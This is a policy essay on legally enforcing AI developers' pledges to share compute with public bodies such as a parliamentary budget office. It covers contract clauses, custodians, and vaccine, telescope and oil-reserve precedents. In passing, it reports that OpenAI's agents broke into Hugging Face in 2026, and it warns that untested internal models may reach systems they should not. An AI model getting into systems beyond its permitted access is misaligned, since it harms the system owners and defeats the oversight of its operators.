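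The European Union's suit against AstraZeneca tested a supply contract during a severe shortage. In August 2020, before any regulator had approved the company's Covid-19 vaccine, the European Commission ordered 300 million doses for member states, with an option on 100 million more. AstraZeneca promised to use its "best reasonable efforts" to make and deliver them. The contract defined these as the efforts a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need for a vaccine.

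The EU expected all 300 million doses from AstraZeneca by the end of June 2021. By the end of March it had received about 30 million, roughly a quarter of what it had expected by then. AstraZeneca blamed low yields at a plant in Belgium and argued that it had promised only to try to deliver those quantities. Meanwhile, its British plants were supplying the United Kingdom, which the company's chief executive said had reached a deal three months before the EU.

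The Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels on 26 April 2021 and asked for a penalty of €10 per dose for each day of delay. On 18 June, a judge ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses in three batches by 27 September, or pay €10 for each missing dose. This penalty was more than five times the price per dose, which a Belgian minister had revealed to be about €1.78. The judge found that AstraZeneca should have used its British plants, which the contract listed as production sites. But the order gave the EU far fewer doses than it had asked for, and AstraZeneca had already delivered most of them by then. The judge also found that the EU had no right to priority over other customers.

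The two sides settled on 3 September. AstraZeneca agreed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022, nine months later than first planned, and to give capped price rebates for late deliveries.

The case took 53 days to produce an order and 130 days to settle, which is fast for a commercial dispute but would be slow in an AI race. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, as in the scenario from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it would grow by about 60% in 53 days. The EU could also buy vaccine from other companies while it waited, but a budget office might find no other developer willing to sell it compute.

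If a developer promised only its "best reasonable efforts" and then ran short of chips, its lawyers could argue that any sensible company in its position would have put its own research first. The EU's vaccine contract with AstraZeneca offered some protection through another clause, in which the company stated that it had no conflicting obligations to other customers, but enforcing that clause meant arguing over what those customers' contracts required. A compute contract should state a quantity and specify whose share is cut first in a shortage.

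### The main clauses of a compute contract

The wording suggested earlier for OpenAI's pledge covers the mix of chips, the model version, reporting and how much OpenAI may cut the compute in a shortage. A contract also needs clauses for when the developer wants to get out.

| Clause | Possible wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | The office pays for electricity and shares its scored forecasts | A court may not enforce a gift |
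| Right to sue | The budget office is a party and may sue in its own name | The residents in *Martinez* could not sue |
| Quantity | 36 million H100-equivalent hours a month or 5% of the fleet, whichever is greater | A fixed amount shrinks relative to a growing fleet |
| Duty | The developer must deliver, whatever efforts it has made | "Best reasonable efforts" invites argument |
| Other customers | No other contract has a prior claim on this compute | The developer may promise the same chips twice |
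| Excuses | Only physical causes such as power failures | Competition or a high price could become an excuse |
| Agreed damages | The month's highest price for each missing hour, plus the office's costs | Ordinary damages may be too low |
| Court order | Both sides accept that money is an inadequate remedy and that a court may order delivery | The developer may prefer to pay |
| Successors | The duty binds subsidiaries and any buyer of the chips | The developer may move its fleet to another company |
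| Changes | None for four years without a published vote of parliament | The developer may press the office to waive its rights |

A judge doesn't have to accept the parties' view that money would be an inadequate remedy, but may give it some weight. The clause that excuses a developer from providing compute probably needs the most careful drafting. If it is too loose, a developer could count a customer's large order as a shortage, or run its chips so hard that it had to take the public's share offline for maintenance.

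Even a well-drafted contract can't fully protect the office if the developer goes bankrupt. American bankruptcy law would generally let the developer drop the contract, leaving the office to claim money alongside other creditors. Prepaid capacity held by a trustee might be safer.

Drafting also doesn't help if the developer refuses to sign. Microsoft got a definite sum because it had something OpenAI needed, and a budget office has less to offer.

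### Flu vaccine promised before the pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) had virus samples that vaccine makers needed. In the 2000s, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with WHO because companies used such samples to make vaccines that poorer countries then struggled to buy. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A company that receives samples of potential pandemic flu viruses from WHO's laboratory network must now sign a contract, which WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* describes as legally binding.

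In WHO's model contract, makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two of six commitments:

- Donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine production.
- Reserve at least 10% of it for WHO to buy at affordable prices.
- Donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments.
- Reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices.
- License their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms.
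- License it free of royalties.

Either vaccine percentage can be negotiated within a range of 5% to 20%. Both apply to "real time" production, so WHO should get its share as the company makes the vaccine. In the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, poorer countries often had to wait for doses that richer ones did not need. In a compute contract, monthly delivery would likewise keep recipients from having to wait for compute that the developer did not need.

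WHO has had moderate success with these contracts. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that they have secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. The first nine vaccine makers to sign bargained hard. Only Novartis promised to donate 10%, while the others offered 7.5% to 9%, and most reserved only another 2% to 2.5% for purchase. At that stage, nine other manufacturers that used the laboratory network had not signed a contract. Some companies were also starting to work from published genetic sequences, so they needed neither a sample nor a contract. A budget office would likewise lose its bargaining power if the developer found another source for what the office offered.

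The contracts are still untested in an emergency. They cover influenza, and the last flu pandemic began in 2009, two years before the framework existed. Covid-19 comes from a coronavirus, so it did not trigger them. WHO therefore appears never to have called for a delivery.

The model contract provides for binding arbitration but leaves liability, termination and force majeure (the events that excuse a party from performing) for each company to negotiate. WHO would also have to compete with governments that have their own contracts. For example, the UK Health Security Agency's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity* (2023), with the vaccine maker Seqirus, runs to 153 pages. A government might also keep vaccine inside its borders regardless of what the contracts required. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia. A government that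 wanted a developer's chips for its own emergency could disrupt a compute contract in the same way.

Countries are trying to extend the scheme beyond flu. According to The Independent Panel (2025), the Pandemic Agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 has a target share of 20% of real-time production. At least half of that would be donated. The United States, which had announced its withdrawal from WHO, took no part in the agreement. The Assembly left the detailed terms to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex. In September 2025, negotiators were still preparing a first draft for the 2026 Assembly, according to WHO (2025). Countries evidently found it easier to accept a percentage than to settle the terms on which companies would have to deliver it.

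### Why developers might sign now and refuse later

Vaccine makers sign WHO's contracts before anyone knows which virus will spread or whose vaccine will work. AI developers don't yet know which of them will lead. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that some agreements are possible only during such uncertainty. It compares them to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but not after lightning has struck the house.

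Forethought mainly discusses agreements to share power and wealth, for instance between the United States and China. Its reasoning also applies to a contract requiring whichever developer takes the lead to supply compute to public bodies. The leader would bear most of the cost, but other developers may benefit, because a well-equipped budget office can check the leader's claims and resist its lobbying for rules that shut out competitors.

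Let p be a developer's estimate of its own chance of leading, C the cost of the contract if it leads and B the benefit if it doesn't. Signing is worthwhile when

**(1 − p) × B > p × C**

Suppose B is $8 billion and C is $5 billion. A developer that thinks it has a 50% chance of leading expects to gain $1.5 billion by signing. At 70%, it expects to lose $1.1 billion. Above about 62%, it should be unwilling to sign, and if it is sure of leading, it expects to lose the full $5 billion. These figures are illustrative, and B is especially hard to estimate. If B were smaller than C, a developer would refuse even at 50%.

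Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If two rivals each believe they have a 70% chance of leading, at least one of them is wrong, but neither would sign. A chief executive who has just raised billions by predicting victory may also find it awkward to sign a contract that makes sense only if the company might lose.

Forethought doubts that ordinary law could enforce many of the agreements it has in mind, partly because courts often won't enforce contracts over future income. A compute contract should be easier to enforce, because the developer already owns or rents chips and companies routinely sign supply contracts that last for years. Forethought also worries that people might agree to terms with huge consequences before they understand them. It suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake and providing a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived from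 the start. A cap would be easy to add to a compute contract, and 5% is already modest. A power to void the contract is more dangerous, because a developer that had taken the lead would have a strong incentive to claim that the deal had been a mistake.

One reader of the essay objected that powerful parties have often broken agreements they made when they were weaker. An agreement signed early gives the budget office a claim, but the developer may be much more powerful by the time the office has to enforce it.

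### Duties in a company's charter

A developer could instead put the pledge in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company and sets limits on its directors. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the certificate.

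The public can do little to enforce that duty. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders because of the public benefit, and they are generally protected if they make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors balance the interests. When OpenAI restructured, a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. If OpenAI went public, a foundation that cared about forecasting could buy enough shares to sue, but it would still have to show that the directors had failed to balance the interests properly.

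A certificate that named a 5% share and the budget office would leave the directors much less room for judgment. Shareholders could still vote to amend it or to give up the company's status as a benefit corporation. xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024. A certificate therefore protects the pledge better if someone outside the company can block changes to it.

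### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so its 2025 restructuring gave two state officials unusual leverage. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, its mission makes the beneficiaries "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Both agreed not to oppose the new structure in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI.

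Under those undertakings, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the operating company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can halt a model's release. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI also agreed to publish annual reports on its progress toward the mission and to give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

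None of the undertakings sets an amount of compute for safety research or public-interest analysis. The closest is the company's promise to give the foundation access to its models, software interfaces and staff "without compensation" when the foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the foundation's written consent.

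On paper, this is a strong claim on the company's resources. The foundation could decide that helping legislatures understand AI serves its mission, ask for enough inference to run several hundred agents for a budget office, and overrule the company if the company objected. But the memorandum sets no minimum, so the foundation could ask for nothing. The budget office would have no right to complain, because it is not a party to the memorandum.

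Most of the people who would have to make the request would also receive it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and legal advocates, had warned about this overlap. It argues that the foundation's control means very little if the directors' main loyalty is to the company. The coalition still considered the outcome much better than OpenAI's first proposal, under which only shareholders could have acted if the company neglected its mission.

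The same statement describes a promise much like a compute pledge. The OpenAI Charter, a set of principles from 2018, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly capable AI first, and start helping it. The attorneys general required the company to adopt the Charter as its principles. Despite its name, the OpenAI Charter is not the company's certificate of incorporation, and the coalition points out that the promise would have to be in the certificate to be legally binding.

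The attorneys general have since shown that they are willing to act. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over a July 2026 incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026, California sued the foundation and the company over the same incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on a breach of the 2025 memorandum. It concerns safeguards and allegedly misleading statements about them, not compute.

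According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders, $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. An order to surrender profits would matter most to a developer that had broken a compute pledge to gain an advantage, because it targets the gain. The state might use its unfair competition law against a developer that lied about such a pledge, though a court would have to decide how many violations one false statement counts as.

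The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and answered subpoenas largely with material that was already public. OpenAI disputes the state's account, and its spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the allegation is true, even a state official with subpoena powers and a right to quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff had trouble finding out what had happened.

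## The case for placing the compute with a third party

Courts and attorneys general act after a developer has broken its promise, and by then the developer may have used the compute for months. The developer could instead hand the compute to a custodian in advance, a third party that holds it for a parliament's budget office and other beneficiaries. The developer would then have little to gain by changing its mind, because it would no longer control the chips.

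### Why custody can beat a penalty

Unlike a penalty, custody lowers the gain from a breach. If h is the fraction of the pledged value that the developer can still take back or withhold after the handover, breach pays only when

**h × G > q(F + R)**

As before, G is the gain from redirecting all the compute, q is the chance of detection and punishment in time, and F + R is the penalty plus lost goodwill. In the earlier example of a fierce race, G was $5 billion, but the expected cost of breach was only $2.4 billion under strong checks. With a custodian, the same checks are enough if the developer can recover less than 48% of the compute's value. Under weak checks, the expected cost is $0.9 billion and the limit falls to 18%. If the developer can recover nothing, the pledge holds even without checks.

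Chips are suited to being held by a third party because they are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever holds AI chips can keep others from using them, whereas access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder to restrict.

The developer has to hand over the chips while it can still spare them, since a promise to do so next year would be no more binding than the original pledge. Custody also covers only compute that already exists, so keeping the share at 5% of a growing fleet would require new deliveries. The developer could reduce this problem by assigning part of its chip orders to the custodian, so that suppliers deliver those chips directly to the custodian.

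The custodian could still undo the arrangement by selling or lending the chips back to the developer, much as Schelling's third party could agree to call off the bet. The custodian's founding document should forbid this, including sales to customers working for a developer.

### Three things a custodian could hold

Suppose a developer with one million H100-equivalents promises 50,000 of them for three years to the budget office and several other public bodies. That is about 1.3 billion H100-equivalent hours. Suppose it also keeps its best model for its own research. A third-party custodian could hold the chips themselves, cloud capacity the developer has paid for in advance, or a guaranteed right to use the developer's models.

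| | Chips in the custodian's data center | Prepaid cloud capacity | Access to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls power and maintenance | Custodian | Cloud company | Developer |
| Who controls the software | Custodian | Cloud company and custodian | Developer |
| Who controls model updates | Custodian, for models it can obtain | Custodian, for models it can obtain | Developer |
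| How the developer could still withhold value | Give old chips or no money to run them; refuse to license its models | Put pressure on the cloud company; refuse to license its models | Slow the service, lower usage limits, supply a weaker model or switch it off |

A custodian has the most control if it owns the chips, but it also has the most work to do. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $43 million a year, and the custodian would also need a building, engineers and spare parts. A developer could technically keep its promise by delivering 50,000 chips to an organization that can't afford to run them. The gift should therefore include an operating fund and the fast networking equipment that lets many chips run one large model together.

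Wear is a fairly small problem over three years. If 5% of the remaining chips failed at the end of each year and nobody replaced them, the custodian would still get 95% of the promised hours. Chips lose more of their value by falling behind newer ones. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists 472 V100s that American public computing centers still offered to researchers in January 2026, nearly nine years after Nvidia introduced that chip. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in a standard H100, so it is much less suited to running large models.

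With prepaid cloud capacity, the custodian would not have to run a data center. The developer would buy three years of computing from a cloud company and transfer the right to use it to the custodian, with no refund to the developer under any circumstances. The cloud company would replace failed chips, and the contract could let the custodian move to newer ones with the same total computing power.

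But during a shortage, the cloud company would be tempted to resell the same hours at a higher price. The developer might also be its largest customer and press for priority. If the developer runs its own cloud business, as Google does, it should buy the capacity from another company, because otherwise it would still control the chips.

The contract should guarantee hours of compute rather than a sum of money. At $3 an hour, 1.3 billion hours cost about $3.9 billion. If a race drove the price to $10 an hour, a $3.9 billion credit would buy only 30% of those hours.

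Guaranteed access to the developer's models is the easiest of the three for the budget office to use, since the office needs no engineers, and the only one that includes models the developer doesn't publish. But the chips stay in the developer's data centers, so h is close to 1 and the pledge depends mostly on contract terms and audits. The developer could describe a cut in service as an outage, or serve a cheaper version of a model under the same name. It could also keep usage limits low, a problem METR had with OpenAI.

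### What the chips can run

A custodian with its own chips can run open-weight models, which anyone can download but which are generally less capable than the best closed models. The developer might also license an older model that it no longer minds sharing. Either way, the budget office would have plenty of compute but could not use the model that the developer's own researchers and lobbyists were using.

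Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. The table applies that rate to the 50,000 H100-equivalents to give a rough idea of the loss.

| Age of the custodian's model relative to the developer's | H100-equivalents that would do the same work with the developer's model |
|---|---|
| Same model | 50,000 |
| 30 days behind | 40,500 |
| 90 days behind | 26,600 |
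| Six months behind | 13,900 |
| One year behind | 3,800 |

Some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, so the table overstates the effect of using an old model for work it can do. But the older model may not be able to do the hardest tasks at all, and the table doesn't account for that.

### A right to the model the developer uses itself

The wording suggested earlier for OpenAI's pledge promised the most capable model the developer sells, so a developer could comply while keeping a much better one for internal use. A stricter clause would let the custodian run any model that the developer's own researchers use, within 30 days of their first use. The developer could then no longer keep a better model from public-interest analysis by delaying its release, and an auditor could check compliance against the log of research jobs.

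Such a clause creates security risks. If the custodian keeps a copy of the weights, thieves have a second place to attack, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. A public body may struggle to afford the protection that a leading developer can. Even if the weights stay secret, users could train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers. Staff at the budget office would also learn what an unreleased model can do, which rivals and investors would pay to know.

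The model itself may be dangerous. A developer may start using a model internally before it has been fully tested, and the budget office would be giving that model access to confidential bills and tax records. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can get into systems they are not supposed to access.

One precaution is to encrypt the weights so that they can be read only inside a protected part of the chip, which the H100 already has. The developer would supply a key when the custodian installs a new model. It should not have to supply one each time the model runs, because it could then stop the service by withholding the key. Sastry and colleagues discuss control by several parties as a way to prevent risky training runs, but here giving the developer a veto would restore the power that custody is supposed to remove.

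The custodian could also let only vetted staff use the newest model and keep it off the internet. The 30-day delay would leave some time for testing, but it would reduce the work in the table above by about a fifth.

If these precautions aren't good enough, the developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let the custodian use the model remotely, while the custodian held the 50,000 chips as a fallback. If the developer cut off access, the budget office would still have a weaker model. That seems a reasonable compromise until custodians have shown that they can protect weights.

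### Telescope time in Chile

A 1995 agreement between Chile and the European Southern Observatory (ESO), an organization of European states, gives Chilean scientists with good projects up to 10% of the observing time on every telescope "installed or to be installed" by ESO in the country. Chile therefore does not have to bargain for access again when ESO opens a better telescope. A clause covering a developer's future models would work the same way.

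Foreign observatories in Chile were largely closed to Chilean astronomers until the late 1990s, according to *Reaching for the Stars* (Barandiaran, 2015). In 1993 a family sued over the land on which ESO was building its Very Large Telescope, and the dispute led Chilean lawmakers to ask what the country was getting from the foreign observatories. The government had strong bargaining power. In a joint statement on the day the agreement was signed, ESO (1995) said that it could not continue building the telescope, or stay in Chile, unless the state respected its legal immunities.

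ESO's own committee, which includes a Chilean scientist as a full member, awards time on ESO's telescopes. Referees score each proposal from 1 (outstanding) to 5 (useless). Under the agreement, ESO must accept Chilean proposals that score better than 3, up to the reserved share, even if competing proposals from elsewhere score better. At least half of Chile's time on the Very Large Telescope must go to joint projects with astronomers from ESO's member countries.

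The Chilean Telescope Allocation Committee allocates Chile's 10% of observing time on several American and Japanese telescopes. The University of Chile's *Policies for Applications to the Chilean Telescope Allocation Committee* limits applications to scientists and graduate students at Chilean institutions, and scientists must normally live in the country for at least nine months. The committee, made up of local and foreign experts, ranks proposals by merit. If a scientist can't use a night, the committee gives it to the next applicant in the ranking. The committee calls for proposals twice a year and now requires applicants to hide their identities, according to the University of Chile's *Chilean Telescope Allocation Committee*.

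Chilean astronomers have made good use of their reserved telescope time. They asked for about 1,760 hours on the Gemini South telescope between 2008 and 2011 and received 892, according to CONICYT's *Tiempo de Observación Telescopio GEMINI-SUR (2008-2011)* (2012). At ALMA, a large radio observatory, 849 proposals led by Chilean teams won 6,670 hours in the first eight observing cycles, according to ALMA's *Astronomic research in Chile*. These figures show only demand, but the quality of Chilean proposals seems to have risen too. *Preparing an ESO proposal* (2007) said that Chilean proposals were significantly more likely to succeed than ordinary ones and that working with a Chilean partner was a good way to benefit from the reserved time. *Reaching New Heights in Astronomy* (2017), an account of ESO's long-term plans, described Chilean proposals as equal to those from member states and said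 that they regularly won more than the reserved share.

Chile's reserved share of telescope time helped to create more astronomers to use it. Barandiaran reports that four new astronomy departments opened after Chile won its share, with money from ESO and other foreign organizations. The agreement also required the government to spend more on training and research. A budget office would similarly need money for staff as well as chips. It might also outgrow its share. Leighton quotes a Chilean astronomer saying that 10% increasingly falls short of demand, and Barandiaran notes that Hawaiian institutions get 15% and Spanish ones 20%.

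Chile has guaranteed access to ESO's telescopes but not custody of them. The arrangement has worked partly because ESO can't move a telescope off a Chilean mountain, and because losing a tenth of its observing time doesn't threaten ESO's future. An AI developer, by contrast, can move its work to another data center in minutes and may think its survival depends on the chips.

### Oil held by companies and by agencies

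Governments preparing for oil shortages have faced a choice between placing reserves in custody and relying on a company's promise to hold them. Net oil importers in the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, but each country decides who holds them. Britain puts the duty on oil companies. Germany gives it to an agency, the Erdölbevorratungsverband, which refiners and importers must join and pay for.

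An agency can usually borrow more cheaply than a company. If oil costs $80 a barrel, tying up money in 10 million barrels costs $80 million a year for a company that needs a 10% return and $24 million for an agency that can borrow at 3%. Companies already have tanks, though, and may be able to count some of the oil they keep for everyday business. That makes their stocks cheaper than they look, but also less useful, because a refinery can't give up oil it needs to keep running.

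The saving on interest would matter less for chips, which can lose a quarter or more of their value in a year. A developer already has the buildings and engineers, so a custodian would probably pay more per chip-hour.

The main argument for an agency is that it is more reliable. In an emergency, a government that relies on companies typically lowers the amount of oil they must hold, which allows them to sell but doesn't force them to. A company that expects prices to rise may prefer to wait. An agency has no such motive, and the government can order it to release the oil. An AI developer that holds the public's chips during a race is in a similar position to the oil company, but has a much stronger reason to keep them.

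Many countries also let companies meet part of their duty with "tickets", which are paid options to buy oil that another company holds. Tickets are cheap because nobody has to build a new tank. They resemble prepaid cloud capacity and share its weakness, since the oil stays with a business that will want it most in a shortage.

A custodian can also hold the wrong resource. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, IEA members made 60 million barrels available. The US government offered 30 million barrels of crude oil from its own reserve and sold only 11 million. The storm had shut refineries, so the country was short of petrol as well as crude, and European petrol helped to fill the gap. A custodian that held chips but had no good model to run on them would have a similar problem.

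The budget office should use its compute every week, rather than save it for an emergency like an oil reserve, because the chips are losing value and its staff need the practice.

### Computing given to American researchers

Several AI companies have already given compute to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a public program. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot in January 2024 to connect American researchers and teachers with computing, data and models. The pilot serves scientific research and education, so most of its projects are not public-interest analysis.

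The largest gifts came from firms that sell computing. NSF lists $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million in support from Nvidia, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud service. Nvidia's contribution was to run for two years, according to its *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and effects on society, plus up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model.

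These amounts are tiny beside the 50,000-chip example. At $3 an hour, Nvidia's $24 million would pay for 8 million chip-hours, which 50,000 chips supply in less than a week. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* describes the cloud company's gift of one million H100 hours, which the same number of chips would supply in 20 hours. Much of the pilot's computing came from systems NSF already had, according to CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*. The federally supported systems on Dahan's list include 1,360 H100s and similar chips.

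The pilot required researchers to work in the United States, publish their results openly and use their allocation within 12 months. Independent reviewers judged the proposals, but a committee with a representative from every provider matched the successful ones to resources and could change the amount awarded. A budget office that wanted to check a developer's claims might not want that developer on the committee. The pilot partly addressed this by letting applicants who asked only for government-funded resources keep their proposals hidden from the companies. The process was also slow, because applicants could wait three months for a decision and up to three more weeks for access, although smaller start-up requests took two weeks.

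The donors had other ways to steer the work. On its larger machines, Microsoft gave preference to projects that could start immediately and use the chips fully. It later offered up to $3.5 million in credits for projects on drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*.

Some of the commercial computing became unavailable before the two years were over. In September 2025, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause", and Dahan's slides still listed all three that way the following January. Neither presentation gives a reason, and the companies may already have supplied everything they had promised. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were still listed as available.

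The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run the program. The center will build a national portal, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply computing. NSF announced no new amounts from companies with the award. When NSF was seeking bids for the center, FedScoop reported that Congress had not authorized a full-scale version of the program. The center therefore has five years of funding for its staff and portal, but companies can still decide each time whether to give more compute.

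## The case for conditions on government contracts and export licences

The NAIRR pilot has little to withhold from a company that gives it less compute than promised. A government has more leverage over a company that wants a contract or an export licence, because it can ask for a share of compute in return and refuse further business if the company doesn't deliver it. An agency can introduce such a condition fairly quickly because, unlike a rule covering all developers, it binds only the companies that accept it. However, a developer can escape the condition by selling to someone else.

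### What developers want from governments

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is an average of at most $100 million a year, while 5% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is about $2.5 billion.

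A developer that made a profit of $30 million a year on such a contract would not accept a condition that cost more than that each year, unless the contract brought other advantages. At $3 an hour, $30 million buys 10 million chip-hours, or about 1,100 H100-equivalents running all year. That might be plenty for one budget office, but it is far fewer than 50,000.

The inequality used earlier shows the same limit. If L is the profit a developer would lose on future government business, breach pays when

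**G > q(F + R + L)**

With the earlier figures for a fierce race under strong checks, the pledge would hold only if L were more than $3.25 billion, and no single contract like Anthropic's is nearly that large.

Permission to build may be worth more to a developer than a contract. On 5 November 2026, two days after American voters approved dozens of measures to limit AI infrastructure, OpenAI promised to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades that its data centers need. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that the company will publish the terms for each site in a "local compact" and wants lawmakers to make some of its commitments mandatory. None of the commitments concerns a share of compute, but a state could ask for a share as a term of the compact, and a developer that needed the site would find it hard to refuse.

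### Terms in a government contract

The Defense Department has shown how quickly a purchasing condition can spread. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services. The department's deadline for Anthropic to accept the clause expired seven weeks later. The government could add a clause on compute to contracts in the same way, though that clause would have a weaker legal basis.

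A 1949 American law lets the president set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. When President Biden used it in 2021 to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, several appeals courts blocked the rule, largely because they thought it went beyond purchasing. A clause that reserved compute for testing the AI an agency was buying would probably survive a legal challenge, but compute for a legislature's forecasts has much less to do with the purchase. Federal agencies also generally can't add to the budget Congress gave them by collecting free goods from contractors. Congress would therefore do best to authorize the condition itself.

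Compliance with a contract condition is easier to check than compliance with a voluntary pledge, because the government can write audit rights into the contract and require the developer to certify each month that it has delivered its compute hours. If the developer knowingly certifies falsely, the government could sue under the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. Employees who know of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, usually 15% to 30%. OpenAI's safety researchers had no such incentive to come forward when they didn't receive the compute they had been promised.

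In 2016 the Supreme Court held that a false statement violates the False Claims Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay, and that if the government paid despite knowing of the violation, this is strong evidence that the statement was not material. An agency that liked a developer's product and overlooked a few missed deliveries could therefore weaken later claims.

A developer that breaks the condition can lose the contract and get a poor performance record, which counts against it in later bids. In serious cases, an agency can bar the developer from all federal contracts, generally for up to three years. Agencies may use this power to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers, but not to punish them.

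### How an export licence could reach a model developer

The US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and can attach conditions to each licence. A company that breaks a condition can lose the right to export and face a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. On shipments worth $2.4 billion, the maximum fine would be $4.8 billion, far more than a company would save in a year by breaking most compute pledges.

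The company facing that fine is usually a chip seller or a data center operator, though. American developers use most of their chips at home and need no export licence for them. A condition could still reach a developer in one of these ways:

- The developer builds a data center abroad and needs a licence to equip it, so the condition binds it directly.
- A cloud company needs the licence and must reserve part of the site's capacity for public bodies. It then has less to rent to the developer, or charges more for it.
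- The chip seller may sell only to customers that accept the condition in their purchase contracts.

There are precedents for the last two. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centers that supply "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The rule depends on whom a data center serves, and an auditor of a compute share would have to check the same thing. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud providers that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). If a chipmaker can ask customers where their revenue comes from, it can ask them to set aside 5% of their chips. The chipmaker would be reluctant to police its biggest customers,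 but those customers would have little choice but to comply while chips are scarce.

A cloud company can reserve chips but can't hand over its tenant's models. The two kinds of condition compare as follows.

| | Contract condition | Export licence condition |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Purchasing law and the contract's own terms | Export Control Reform Act |
| Who is bound | Developers that sell to the government | Mostly chip sellers and data center operators |
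| How officials check | Certificates and audits | Reports, tests of chips and checks on the end user |
| Cost of a breach | Lost business, and triple damages for a false claim | A fine of up to twice the transaction's value, and loss of the right to export |
| What the public could get | Chips and access to models | Chips, and models only if the developer agrees |
| Easiest way out | Stop selling to the government | Keep the chips in the United States |

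### Washington's share of Nvidia's sales to China

The United States has already asked a chipmaker for a share of its revenue, rather than its compute, in return for export licences. In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with export controls. Trump had asked for 20%, but Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, negotiated it down. According to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025), Trump recalled telling Huang that Nvidia should pay the United States in return for being allowed to sell the chips.

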